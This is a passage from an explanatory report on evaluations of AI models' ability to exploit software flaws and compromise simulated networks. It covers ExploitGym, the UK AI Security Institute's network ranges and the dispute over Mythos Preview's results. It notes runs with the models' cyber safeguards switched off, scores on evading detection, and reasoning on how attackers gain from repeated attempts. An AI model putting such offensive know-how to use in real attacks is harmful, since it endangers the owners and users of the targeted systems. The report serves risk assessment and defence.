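*ExploitGym* (2026) covers 898 real flaws in a wider range of software. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to run code with privileges it should not have. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15, with a limit of two hours per flaw. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if attacks through a different flaw also count. These runs had some common defences switched off, which makes the task easier than a real attack.

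Nobody could score 100% on ExploitGym, because some of its flaws do not allow the required attack. Its creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the flaws probably allow it. If the maximum score is 65%, Mythos Preview's 17% means it succeeded on about 27% of the flaws that allow the attack. In November, OpenAI reported 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work, and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If those runs used the same flaws and settings, GPT-6 Cyber's score is about three-quarters of that maximum.

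OpenAI's work on Linux shows the same gap between confirming flaws and exploiting them. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had built exploits for 166.

### From exploits to an operation

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Its network "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers, and the full attack requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and setting off an alert carries no penalty.

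In the AI Security Institute's spring 2026 tests, Mythos Preview completed this attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Mythos Preview also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

Both networks had weaknesses that the builders had put there for a model to find. The institute's newest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models in the title solved it in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

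| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Being very good at finding flaws in source code, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in DeepsecBench, was not enough to get through this network.

The newer models' success also has limits. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The models' ability to avoid detection has not improved along with their other skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks,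 the two models scored 52% and 51%.

### The dispute over Mythos

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic had said. It reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure attacks, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had found the two models equally good, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

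Leading models already scored close to the maximum on every test Epoch AI could find for detecting flaws in source code, so it turned to public records instead. At 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work. The number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as on how good the model is, and these records don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

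Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

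Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check the claim about false alarms directly. In April, Schneier and Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that Anthropic had not reported how often Mythos flagged sound code. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings on 89% of roughly 200 reports. That figure covers only the reports the contractors reviewed, so it doesn't show how many other false alarms the model raised.

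Later evidence answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't show what share of non-vulnerable code Mythos flags. Cloudflare and the curl maintainers both remarked on how few false alarms Mythos raised, although four out of five reports at curl were false alarms. In Semgrep's August test, 80% of Mythos's reports were correct.

Newer tests make it easier to compare how well models discover vulnerabilities. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges based on current software and devices, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Some challenges require a new flaw and others a known one, so the score still combines discovery with exploitation. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models on 100 web applications without showing them the source code, and counts a success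 only if the model proves every step of the attack. Claude Opus 5 led in November with 22 successes.

### How a low score can understate the danger

The detector in the first section that found only one of the 50 flaws had an F1 of 0.04. It is nearly useless to a defender, who has to fix all 50, but one flaw may be enough for an attacker.

False alarms also matter less to an attacker. At 1% prevalence, where Detector C's F1 is 0.14, only eight of its 107 reports are real flaws. A security team has to read them all, but an attacker who has a copy of the software can test them automatically and discard the 99 that fail. If each real flaw had a one in ten chance of leading to a working exploit, the attacker would have a 57% chance of getting at least one exploit from the eight.

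Repetition has the same effect. If a model succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. But attempts on the same target are rarely independent. Shi and colleagues found that an agent that fails a task usually fails it again unless it receives feedback. The calculation is more realistic for an attacker who tries many programs and doesn't care which one turns out to be vulnerable.

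Wang and colleagues' results show that models with low benchmark scores can still find new flaws in real software. GPT-5 scored 22% on CyberGym. When they ran it on the current versions of 431 open-source projects, without descriptions of the flaws, it found 22 that nobody had reported. GPT-4.1, which scored about 9% on CyberGym, found seven. Attackers can also combine methods. In another experiment, no single harness got GPT-4.1 much above 9%, but four harnesses together solved 18.4% of the tasks.

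An attacker can't always test reports without risk. Many companies run software that outsiders cannot copy, and failed attempts on a live system may alert its defenders. So the advantage is greatest for open-source software and products that anyone can install.

### Three readers, three sets of figures

A defender wants to fix as many flaws as possible with limited staff. An assessor of attack risk wants to know the worst that someone could do with the model. A buyer has to choose between products.

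| | Figures needed |
|---|---|
| Defender | Recall for each type of flaw; false alarms per real flaw at a realistic prevalence; how often severity ratings are right |
| Risk assessor | Chance of at least one complete attack in many attempts, with safeguards off and the best available harness; cost and human help per success; whether anyone was defending the target |
| Buyer | Confirmed flaws and total cost, including review time, for each product on the buyer's own code, with safeguards on; variation between runs |

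A test that is useful to one of these readers can mislead another. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 for taking over a network matters a great deal to a risk assessor. A buyer learns little from it because the version on sale has safeguards that may block even legitimate security work. The cheapest adequate model may be the best choice for a buyer. In BB Arena, Hy4 Flash solved only nine of the 100 applications, but it had the lowest cost per success, at $1.24.

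A risk assessor should also be wary of a low score from a test run on a small budget, because a determined attacker would spend more. Removing Shi and colleagues' $10 limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate by about 25 points.
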